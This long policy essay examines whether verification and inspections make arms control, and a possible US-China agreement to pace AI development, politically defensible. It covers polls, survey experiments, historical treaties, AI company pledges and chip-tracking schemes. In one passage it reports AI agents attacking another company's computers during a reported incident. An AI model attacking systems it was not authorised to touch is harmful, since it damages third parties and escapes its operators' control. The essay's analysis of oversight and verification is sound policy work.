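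Respondents still favoured more extensive on-site inspections by 3 to 1, even though the question mentioned Soviet inspectors in the United States. Nearly half wanted to be "100% certain" that Moscow was complying, which no treaty could offer, but almost as many would accept much less certainty to get an agreement. The summit had just raised Reagan's popularity, which probably made these answers more generous. In a study published a few months later, the pollster Daniel Yankelovich still found scepticism and even cynicism about the Soviets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shift Found in American View of Soviets*.

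Polls like these can show that two opinions go together, but not that one causes the other. Even if people who trusted the inspections were much more likely to support the treaty, some of them might have supported it because they liked Reagan, and then assumed its inspections would work.

### Staying in a treaty that the other side may be breaking

Thirty-one years later, pollsters asked about the same treaty when cheating was no longer hypothetical. In October 2018 President Trump had said he would leave the INF treaty because Russia had deployed a missile that the treaty banned. *Survey on Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2019), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, asked 1,131 registered voters about the treaty in January 2019. They first read a short briefing, which mentioned the treaty's "unprecedented on-site inspections" and said that each country accused the other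 of violations and denied its own. They then read and rated an argument for each side of the debate.

In the end, 66 percent wanted to stay in the treaty and 30 percent wanted to begin withdrawing. Among Republicans, 80 percent had found the argument for withdrawal convincing, but 55 percent still wanted to stay. The main point of that argument was that the United States could not let Russia cheat without consequences. Steven Kull, who directs the programme, told the Center for Public Integrity, which had advised on the survey, that concerns about Russian cheating were substantial but not strong enough to override support for the treaty.

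A voter could reject withdrawal without deciding that Russian cheating was acceptable. Voting to stay also meant voting to "redouble efforts" to settle both sides' concerns with Russia. The withdrawal option gave Russia six months to change course, but the argument for it also said that leaving would free the United States to build missiles for use in Asia, so the vote was not only about whether to punish violations.

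The briefing may have mattered too. *Americans and Russians Agree We're Heading Towards New Arms Race*, which covers a joint survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Levada Center, a Russian pollster, found both publics split over leaving the treaty. Maryland's method shows what people conclude after hearing balanced arguments from experts, but a president has to deal with people who have heard a few slogans.

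The Maryland survey also can't isolate the effect of inspection, because every respondent read the same sentence about it. That sentence was out of date, since the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The programme's question about extending New START can't isolate the effect either. Its briefing, reproduced in Voice of the People's *Nuclear Weapons*, told respondents that the treaty had extensive verification and allowed 18 on-site inspections per side each year. A comparison group that read nothing about inspections would have shown how much of the support depended on them.

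### What the experiments on hawks and doves measured

An experiment can provide such a comparison. Researchers write two versions of a story that differ in one detail, randomly assign each respondent to read one, and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, any large difference in the answers must come from that detail.

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used a survey experiment to test whether hawks have an advantage at home when they make peace. American respondents read about a president, described as either a hawk or a dove, who was dealing with China. In half of the stories he withdrew troops as a peaceful gesture, and in the other half he kept to the status quo. According to Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban*, withdrawing troops raised disapproval of a dove by 35.4 percentage points but of a hawk by only 12. The hawk's advantage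 of about 23 points is large for a survey experiment, and it supports the theory that a leader's reputation provides political cover.

The troop withdrawal in the experiment was unpopular even when a hawk ordered it, whereas large majorities had supported the INF treaty, and Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84 to 88 percent of Americans, across party lines, supported arms control talks with Russia and China. One likely reason for the difference is that the president in the experiment acted first, with no promise from China in return and no way to check what China did next. If so, reciprocity and verification might remove much of the penalty that doves face. But a troop withdrawal differs from an arms treaty in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that they would.

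The researchers then told respondents whether China had answered with friendship or taken advantage of the United States, and asked again whether they approved of the president. This step resembles verification, because respondents learn what the rival did. But the researchers present China's response as fact, whereas real monitoring can lead to long disputes, like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

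In 2021 the same two political scientists tested how people respond when a rival makes the overture. Respondents read that a Russian leader had closed some of his military bases in the Arctic, then said whether the American president should close some too. The United States was described as the stronger power in the region in one experiment and the weaker in the other. The table shows how support for closing American bases varied with the size of the Russian gesture, and how much higher it was when the Russian leader was dovish rather than hawkish.

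| Balance in the Arctic | Russian gesture | Support for closing US bases | Added by a dovish Russian leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stronger (2,186 respondents) | Closes 1 of 7 bases | 37% | 16 points |
| US stronger | Closes 5 of 7 bases | 45% | 12 points |
| US weaker (2,389 respondents) | Closes 1 of 9 bases | 18% | Under 3 points |
| US weaker | Closes 7 of 9 bases | 44% | 6 points |

Support rose most, by 26 points, when the larger gesture turned a Russian advantage into an American one. Trust in the Russian leader made much less difference when the United States would remain behind. In both experiments, respondents were 31 points more likely to think that a dovish Russian leader sincerely wanted peace after he closed a single base. This belief raised support for closing bases by 16 points when the United States was stronger. When the United States was weaker, the effect was only about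 5 points and might have been due to chance.

Inspections would not satisfy people who think an agreement would weaken their country even if the rival complied, just as they did not resolve Trump's complaints about the Iran nuclear deal. The 1987 poll for the Committee on the Present Danger supports this, since a Soviet advantage put off as many people as a lack of verification did.

### The experiment that is missing

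Neither study varied whether there would be inspections. In a direct test, all respondents would read about the same agreement, such as a limit on the computing power that the United States and China may use to train AI systems. Half would be told that inspectors from each country could visit the other's data centres, and the other half would be told that each government would report its own activity.

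A simple version of the experiment would be misleading, because respondents who read that China had agreed to admit inspectors might conclude that China was friendlier than they had thought. In the earlier example of the doubtful legislator, mentioning inspectors would then raise both q, her belief that the rival will comply, and d, the chance of detecting cheating. Researchers could reduce this problem by telling everyone that China had offered to accept inspectors, and varying only whether the final agreement used them. They would also have to tell the comparison group plainly that the agreement had no inspectors, because people who read nothing about inspection may assume that an arms agreement includes it.

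The experiment would need many respondents. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5 percent level of significance, when a share p of people support the agreement, each of the two groups needs about

n = 15.7 · p(1 − p) / δ²

If support is near 50 percent and inspections add 5 points, a study would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect the difference. Both Arctic experiments had fewer participants in total than this would require.

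Even a well-designed experiment measures only how one sentence affects a person who reads it once, alone, and hears no rebuttal. Leaders have to defend an inspection clause for months while opponents look for its weaknesses. Many people may have heard more about the 24-day delay that critics attacked in the Iran nuclear deal than about the deal's inspections. A sentence that adds 5 points of support on its own might add nothing after such an attack, or might even reduce support by prompting people to think about cheating.

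Researchers could test this too by showing an attack on the inspections to half of each group. But to detect a 5-point change in the effect of the inspections, they would need four groups of about 3,140 people each, or more than 12,500 in total. They would also have to choose which attack to show, whereas real opponents would presumably find the most damaging one by trial and error.

### Polls on AI and China

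No poll or experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate how verification affects support for an AI agreement with China. The closest academic study is probably *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed people in seven countries about ways to regulate AI, at home or internationally. One background question was whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems even at some cost to its sovereignty. This is relevant to whether people would accept foreign inspectors, but someone can favour international cooperation in general and still doubt that China would keep an agreement.

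The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress competition.

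When pollsters make people choose between the two aims, the results depend on the wording. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of voters in an April survey preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. A September Politico poll, cited in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), found respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults the same month, found that people wanted to slow AI down but that most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. "Stricter rules" may sound like less of a sacrifice than "slowing down", which could explain some of the difference.

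All three polls set American restraint against American competitiveness. None describes an agreement under which China would slow down too, which is the kind of agreement verification is meant to make believable. The polls therefore measure the problem a verified agreement would be meant to solve, but they provide little evidence of how popular such an agreement would be.

The polling suggests who might be open to persuasion. If Politico's respondents had split evenly, at least 13 percent would have believed both that AI could destroy humanity and that it was unacceptable to risk falling behind. A credible promise that China would also slow down should appeal most to these people. Verified equality would not satisfy those who want to stay ahead of China whatever it does.

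A few polls bear more directly on an agreement. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* reports that, in surveys by the Maryland programme, large majorities in both parties supported working with other nations on treaties to regulate large-scale AI. Support could fall if the question named China as the partner. A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found that 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI. The group uses its polling to argue against restrictions on American AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but pollsters found similar distrust of the Soviet Union in 1986. The INF treaty became popular just a year later, so such distrust need not rule out support for an agreement.

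Opinion of China has also become somewhat warmer. In *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, Kafura (2026) reports that 57 percent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation with China in July, while 40 percent wanted to limit its power. This goodwill may not extend to AI. In May, YouGov asked 1,068 Americans whether American companies should share AI research with Chinese ones, and 53 percent said no while 10 percent said yes (*U.S.-China Relations*, 2026). Many voters might see letting inspectors into American data centres as another way of sharing secrets.

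### Are voters the audience that matters?

There is a good case that pollsters ask the wrong people, because the Senate votes on treaties and most voters know little about them. In December 2010, when the Senate approved New START, a Pew survey found that 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Knowledge was not much better at the height of public interest in arms control, when 74 percent of respondents to a December 1987 Los Angeles Times poll had no opinion on START, which Reagan and Gorbachev had just discussed at their summit. The Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024), based on a survey of about 5,000 people in the United States and Europe, found limited knowledge of nuclear arms control in every country. People who haven't heard of a treaty can't be judging its inspection clauses. On this view, verification builds support by persuading informed endorsers,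 and voters follow their party's leaders.

But politicians also think about what voters might learn during the next campaign. Nearly one in four Republicans and independents told the Los Angeles Times that they would vote for the Democratic presidential candidate on this issue alone if conservative Republican senators blocked the INF treaty. Probably few of them would have, since people often exaggerate how much a single issue affects their vote. Yet Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, endorsed the treaty that same week after a long delay, and the newspaper suggested that he may have been considering public opinion. Carlucci had also taken suspicious voters into account when he advised seeking tight verification. CSIS's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* claims more broadly that public pressure influenced every stage of arms control during the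 Cold War.

Surveys of voters may also be a partial guide to how legislators would respond. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer found that elites and ordinary citizens usually respond to experiments in similar ways, and the 2021 Arctic experiments produced much the same results among respondents whose education, income and interest in politics resembled those of politicians. However, no survey reproduces the secret briefings a senator receives or what a senator may gain from defeating the president.

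The most important voters may be a minority whose views are hard to see in national polling figures. Time explained that the long-shot Republican candidates who opposed the INF treaty needed the support of hard-core conservatives to stay in the race. Republican senators considering an AI agreement with China would face a similar difficulty. Kafura finds that 57 percent of Republicans outside Trump's MAGA movement favour cooperation with China, but 63 percent of those inside it would rather limit China's power, and MAGA Republicans make up about three-fifths of the party. A Republican senator would have to explain the agreement's inspections to these voters in a primary, against an opponent with every reason to call the inspections worthless.

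## Do conditional and reciprocal offers protect a leader without full verification?

Opponents can call any inspection worthless, so a leader may want a defence that depends less on inspections. One option is to limit the losses if the rival cheats. The leader can move in small steps and stop when the rival fails to match one. Another way is to make a conditional commitment, meaning a promise that takes effect only once the rival has made it too. The leader can also sign an agreement with an exit clause and leave if it goes wrong. A leader accused of naivety can point to any of these protections, but they work only if somebody notices what the rival does.

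### How each method limits the risk

A leader who moves in small steps can tell critics how little the next one puts at stake. The doubtful legislator from the earlier examples gains 1 if the whole agreement works and loses 3 if the rival cheats throughout and nobody notices. Suppose the two sides split the agreement into five equal steps, and her country stops as soon as it sees that the rival has not matched one. Each unmatched step costs her 0.6. If s is the chance of noticing an unmatched step before taking the next, a rival that cheats from the start costs her on average

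0.6 · [1 − (1 − s)⁵] / s

| Chance of noticing an unmatched step (s) | Her expected loss if the rival cheats | Belief in compliance she needs (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | above 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 2.02 | above 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | above 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.60 | above 0.38 |

Small steps make poor monitoring more useful, because monitors get several chances to notice cheating before the losses add up. Without monitoring, small steps give the leader no protection. Even a rival that matched four steps and cheated on the fifth would leave her slightly ahead, with a gain of 0.8 and a loss of 0.6, but this assumes that the steps are equally important. If the last step decides the race, a rival could cooperate until then and cheat on that step.

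A leader who makes a conditional commitment can say that the country gives up nothing until the rival does. The leader can easily check whether the rival has signed, but a signature doesn't show that the rival is complying. The condition can also block the agreement. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, either never ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. The rule protected governments from accepting the treaty's limits alone, but it has also kept the treaty's on-site inspections from becoming available.

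An exit clause lets a leader say that the country can undo a mistake. The clause helps only if the country finds out that its rival is cheating and can still catch up after leaving the agreement.

### Osgood's plan

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known plan for small steps, which he called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT). Osgood saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side armed out of fear and took the other's weapons as proof of hostile intent. Negotiators could not easily stop it because neither side believed the other's proposals, so he wanted one side to act first.

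Some of Osgood's rules protected the side that started. It had to keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to resist an attack, and could take larger risks only as the rival reciprocated. Other rules were meant to convince the rival. The first side would announce each step in advance, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite some response without dictating its form. It would then carry out the step on schedule whether or not the rival had promised anything, and continue the series for some time even without an answer. Osgood also wanted the steps to be as unambiguous and easy to verify as possible.

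The last rule is about whether the rival can see the first side's restraint. The first side also needs to see the rival's response, and Osgood made this harder by letting the rival choose what form the response takes. If one country stops a weapons test and the other cancels some bombers, critics can argue for months about whether the exchange was equal.

The plan is also politically risky for a leader at home. In the survey experiment by Mattes and Weeks, a president who withdrew troops without any promise from China lost support, and a dove lost far more than a hawk. Under Osgood's plan, a president might have to make several such gestures before the rival reciprocates. The president's best defence is that none of these gestures weakens the country's ability to retaliate.

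### Kennedy's test moratorium

Kennedy had good reason to avoid promises that nobody could check. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume, but the Soviet Union resumed first, in September 1961, with a long series of tests it had evidently prepared in secret. The following March, Kennedy said the United States should never again offer an uninspected moratorium.

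At American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He said this was no substitute for a treaty but might help lead to one. There would be no inspectors, but the promise covered only explosions that the United States could detect from a distance. Anyone who accused him of repeating the mistake of the 1958 moratorium had to explain how the Soviets could hide a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

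The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming some Western broadcasts. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments signed one on 5 August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated these exchanges as a real-life trial of ideas like Osgood's. He also noted that the early steps required little sacrifice. The United States had just finished a large series of tests and needed time to study the results. The case is therefore weaker evidence that gestures create trust, but it shows why Kennedy could go first.

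The treaty let a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Joint Chiefs' four safeguards made withdrawal practical: an extensive programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy promised the Senate's leaders in writing that he would carry them out. The physicist Edward Teller still opposed the treaty, arguing that it would prevent tests needed for missile defence.

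The United States launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions in space a week after the treaty took effect. Neither country is known to have tested a weapon in the atmosphere again, although each sometimes let radioactive debris escape from underground tests. But the safeguards had a drawback, which was that the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it, although all the later ones were underground.

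### The cuts that Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991

On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to respond. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. None of the three announcements provided for inspections.

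START had taken nine years to negotiate, and Bush didn't have that long. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and Washington worried about who would control thousands of small warheads if the Soviet Union broke up. Inspectors could not easily have checked the cuts in any case. Earlier treaties had counted missiles and launchers, and none had let inspectors count warheads in storage.

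Bush didn't need the Senate's consent, and he met little resistance. He told Americans that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer a realistic threat, which left the short-range weapons with little purpose. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, already wanted to get rid of the nuclear artillery. Bush kept nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe, and in the same speech he asked Congress to pay for the B-2 bomber and missile defences. The legislator would therefore have lost almost nothing if Moscow cheated, so even a low q was enough.

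Bush reported in July 1992 that the United States had completed its withdrawals. Russian compliance is much less certain. Russian officials have claimed that they cut their tactical weapons by about three-quarters, but have never published the numbers needed to check this. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, expressed considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments. The Russian government answered that the pledges were not legally binding.

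The uncertainty did not hurt Bush politically, but it may have hurt Obama, because opponents of New START complained that the treaty left out Russia's much larger stock of tactical weapons. An unverified step can protect the leader who takes it but make a later agreement harder to defend.

### What AI companies have offered

Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it weakened that promise so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change keeps Anthropic from falling behind because of its own caution. But Anthropic has to judge its lead without seeing its competitors' unreleased models, and the policy doesn't require anything of those competitors.

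In July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison (2026), its 1,324 signatories asked Washington to back work with other countries on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier", which means slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the tools were for use only if a slowdown ever became necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise reads the letter as a request to prepare, with no call to change the pace yet. The signatories did not offer any restraint of their own, but any later offer would need the kind of tools they requested.

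Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue for preparing early. They read the letter as implying that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. They are uncertain about the risks, so they favour measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

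In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by a July incident in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not others followed.

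Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). In November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Democracies that slowed down alone could therefore usually gain a year at most, but Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". To gain the rest, they would have to widen the lead or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei favours tighter controls on chips going to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

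Amodei's argument relies on the lead much as Osgood's relied on the nuclear deterrent, to let a country take risks without becoming vulnerable. But a lead in AI is much harder to measure. Bauschard asks whether it means a lead in test scores, cyberattack, robotics or the use of AI in factories, since the same country may not be ahead in all of them. A government that wanted to avoid slowing down could choose the measure on which its lead looked smallest.

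The replies were friendly but brief. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development should be paced and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk, who runs another AI company, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, observes that none of the three specified a rate of development, so their endorsements required nothing of them. Altman's promise about evaluators is the exception, because people can check whether he keeps it.

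By late November Anthropic had also acted alone, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). It barred new models that advance the frontier from working on their successors for 14 days, except for safety research, and Amodei asked Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He hoped other companies would find these measures useful.

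This comes closest to Osgood's plan, because Anthropic publicly took a limited step without waiting for a promise from anyone. Like Bush with his cuts, the company had its own reasons. But competitors were under no visible pressure to match the step. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four new models since mid-October.

Draft treaties make reciprocity more explicit. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft built around a coalition led by the United States and China. The table compares it with the other offers.

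| Offer | Condition | Who would judge it | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | A significant lead over competitors | Anthropic | Competitors' unreleased models are secret |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | A slowdown becomes necessary | Governments, presumably | Tools still to be developed |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Democracies slow by no more than their lead over China | No agreed judge or measure of the lead | Evaluators in companies; checks on China unresolved |
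| Altman's reply, September 2026 | None for admitting evaluators | OpenAI | The evaluators |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | None; longer if Anthropic is not satisfied by January | Anthropic | Evaluators could confirm it |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, 2025 | The United States and China both take part | The member states | Tracking of chips and checks on their use |

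### Who checks the companies?

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sinha objects that bank examiners work for a supervisor, whereas an AI company would invite and contract with its own evaluators and keep a narrow right to redact what they publish. David Sacks, a critic of the plan, adds that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Critics could raise the same objections to any finding that favoured the company.

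The companies also have secrets to protect. Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because of concerns about intellectual property. This is a commercial version of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. If companies in the same country cannot resolve this trade-off, the United States and China will find it harder.

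*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal for AI companies, suggests how to avoid having each company judge itself. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of the developers pause if any model fails. In another, the law requires the tests and the pause. Either would give a company more cover with its investors than a private decision to stop, because its competitors would have to stop too. Another reason for an outside judge, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is that Anthropic is winning the race and so has an interest in how everyone else slows down.

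Amodei's plan for China has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements. Sinha replies that satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. He prefers the example of the 1963 test ban treaty, which banned only what the parties could detect.

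A first step that met that standard might involve biosecurity rather than data centres. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* recommends that both countries require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. About 34 percent of the world's providers are in China. Screening would put little burden on AI developers, and each country would benefit from its own rules even if the other were slow to follow. It would let each government see whether the other keeps a small promise, though it would not slow AI development.

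### Does a condition excuse inaction or expose the rival?

A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do can keep racing as long as nobody can show what the rivals are doing. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. She points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and asks what prevents them from agreeing on something. Antitrust law may be one obstacle, since Amodei says that some forms of coordination need government support. *America First*, by mtslive, questions whether a US slowdown has to depend on China's. If no other country can produce a frontier model, the United States may be able to slow down alone.

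One way to test a condition is to ask what the person would do if the rival met it. The blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. One reason is the danger of letting authoritarian states build AI first, but he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. The last two reasons would remain even if China stopped and inspectors confirmed it. So China's behaviour affects how far he would slow down, but may not be what keeps him from supporting a pause.

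Supporters of conditional offers reply that the rival takes the blame if it refuses. Under Kennedy's offer, if the Soviets had tested in the atmosphere that July, the world would have known who had ended the moratorium, and Kennedy could have resumed testing without looking naive or aggressive. But the rival must be able to meet the condition through a visible act, and it must find the result acceptable. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States will need to threaten China to get a mutual deal.

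Amodei's condition does poorly on both counts, because no single Chinese act would satisfy it and he wants the American lead to last. The journalist Alex Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". That may reassure Americans, but it gives Beijing an easy reason to refuse. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's *Global Times* describing the essay as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". He adds that Trump also rejected a slowdown.

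Sinha describes a formal model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that helps show when a conditional offer could work. Two competitors decide whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In the case called Trust, both would rather pause but fear being the only one to do so. A reciprocal promise with some means of checking it could help. In the case called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the time to catch up. Sinha thinks Amodei assumes Subversion. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting the laggard's chip supply does not end it.

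An offer as specific as Kennedy's would give a leader the strongest political cover. For example, the United States could promise to wait 60 days before using each new model for AI research if China did the same. A Chinese refusal would be public, but if China accepted, an American president would still have to explain to the Senate how anyone outside a Chinese laboratory could know whether it had waited.

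## What could monitoring of AI chips prove?

Suppose the United States and China agree to notify each other before carrying out any training run above a set amount of compute. A training run is the process that turns data into a working AI model, and for the largest models it uses thousands of chips for months. The agreement would ban nothing, so it is about the mildest limit the two countries could sign.

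Even so, inspectors would have to establish how many AI chips exist, where they are and what their owners used them for, and find evidence that neither side had hidden a large stock. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the job in much the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a Rand working paper. They point out that a government that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would notice 95 percent of false records but only 40 percent of hidden data centres, the chance of catching a careful cheat is 40 percent. At that detection rate, a legislator in the earlier example would have to believe the chance of compliance was above 67 percent.

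### How many chips a violation would take

Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. If N chips can each perform P operations a second, and achieve a fraction u of that speed in practice, a run lasting t seconds uses

C = N · P · u · t

The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, one H100 performs about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The table shows how many H100s would reach various limits in that time at that rate. The last column gives estimates from Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) of how likely a facility of roughly that size is to be found.

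| Limit on one training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Prospects of finding an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | Nothing outside distinguishes it |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | Good, unless the owner conceals it |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 130,000 | Hard to conceal, but not impossible |

Published proposals would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so the size of the smallest hidden site inspectors would have to find also varies a thousandfold. The strictest proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would require approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP and ban training above 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep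 more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the figures above, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Below that scale, they argue, inspectors would have to check ordinary consumer equipment, since 100 high-end gaming processors have about the computing power of 33 H100s. Their rule would leave more activity unmonitored than one that also covered smaller projects, but a president could much more easily promise that inspectors could enforce it.

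### Counting the chips

The best place to count AI chips is where companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories that make leading AI chips at fewer than 20.

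An inspector would record each chip's serial number at the factory. Each company that later tested the chip, packaged it, built it into a server or installed it would record the chips it received and passed on. The number of chips leaving one stage should match the number arriving at the next, and a shortfall would show where chips had gone missing. Cameras and factory visits would let inspectors check the first count themselves instead of relying on the manufacturer's word.

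This works for new chips, but companies have already sold millions that nobody tracked. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. They think further work could trace much of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Someone might have hidden that many, and a million H100s working together would pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days. Governments could trace more chips by demanding sales records, which Epoch AI had no power to do.

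### Finding out where they are

It is easier to learn who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources.

Under an agreement, each government would declare its sites and the chips at each one. Inspectors would then visit and check the serial numbers of a random sample against the declaration. If a fraction x of the declared chips are missing and the inspectors look for k of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ. For example, if a site declares 50,000 chips and 500 are missing, inspectors who look for 300 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. After the visit, cameras and jointly monitored exits would show whether anyone was moving chips out, much as American inspectors watched what left the missile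 plant at Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this within a year, and that the main obstacle would be political, because each side would have to let in the other's inspectors.

Location verification could reduce the number of visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, so the server can tell which chip replied. The server also times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Timings from several servers narrow the area further.

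The location check might show that a chip is in the right country, but not which building it is in. It also depends on nobody copying the chip's private key, because another device with the same key could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a dependable system would take two to four years. They doubted that the private key already in H100s was safe from a determined government that had the chip.

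### Looking for a hidden stock

Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one open research project whose software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. They caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

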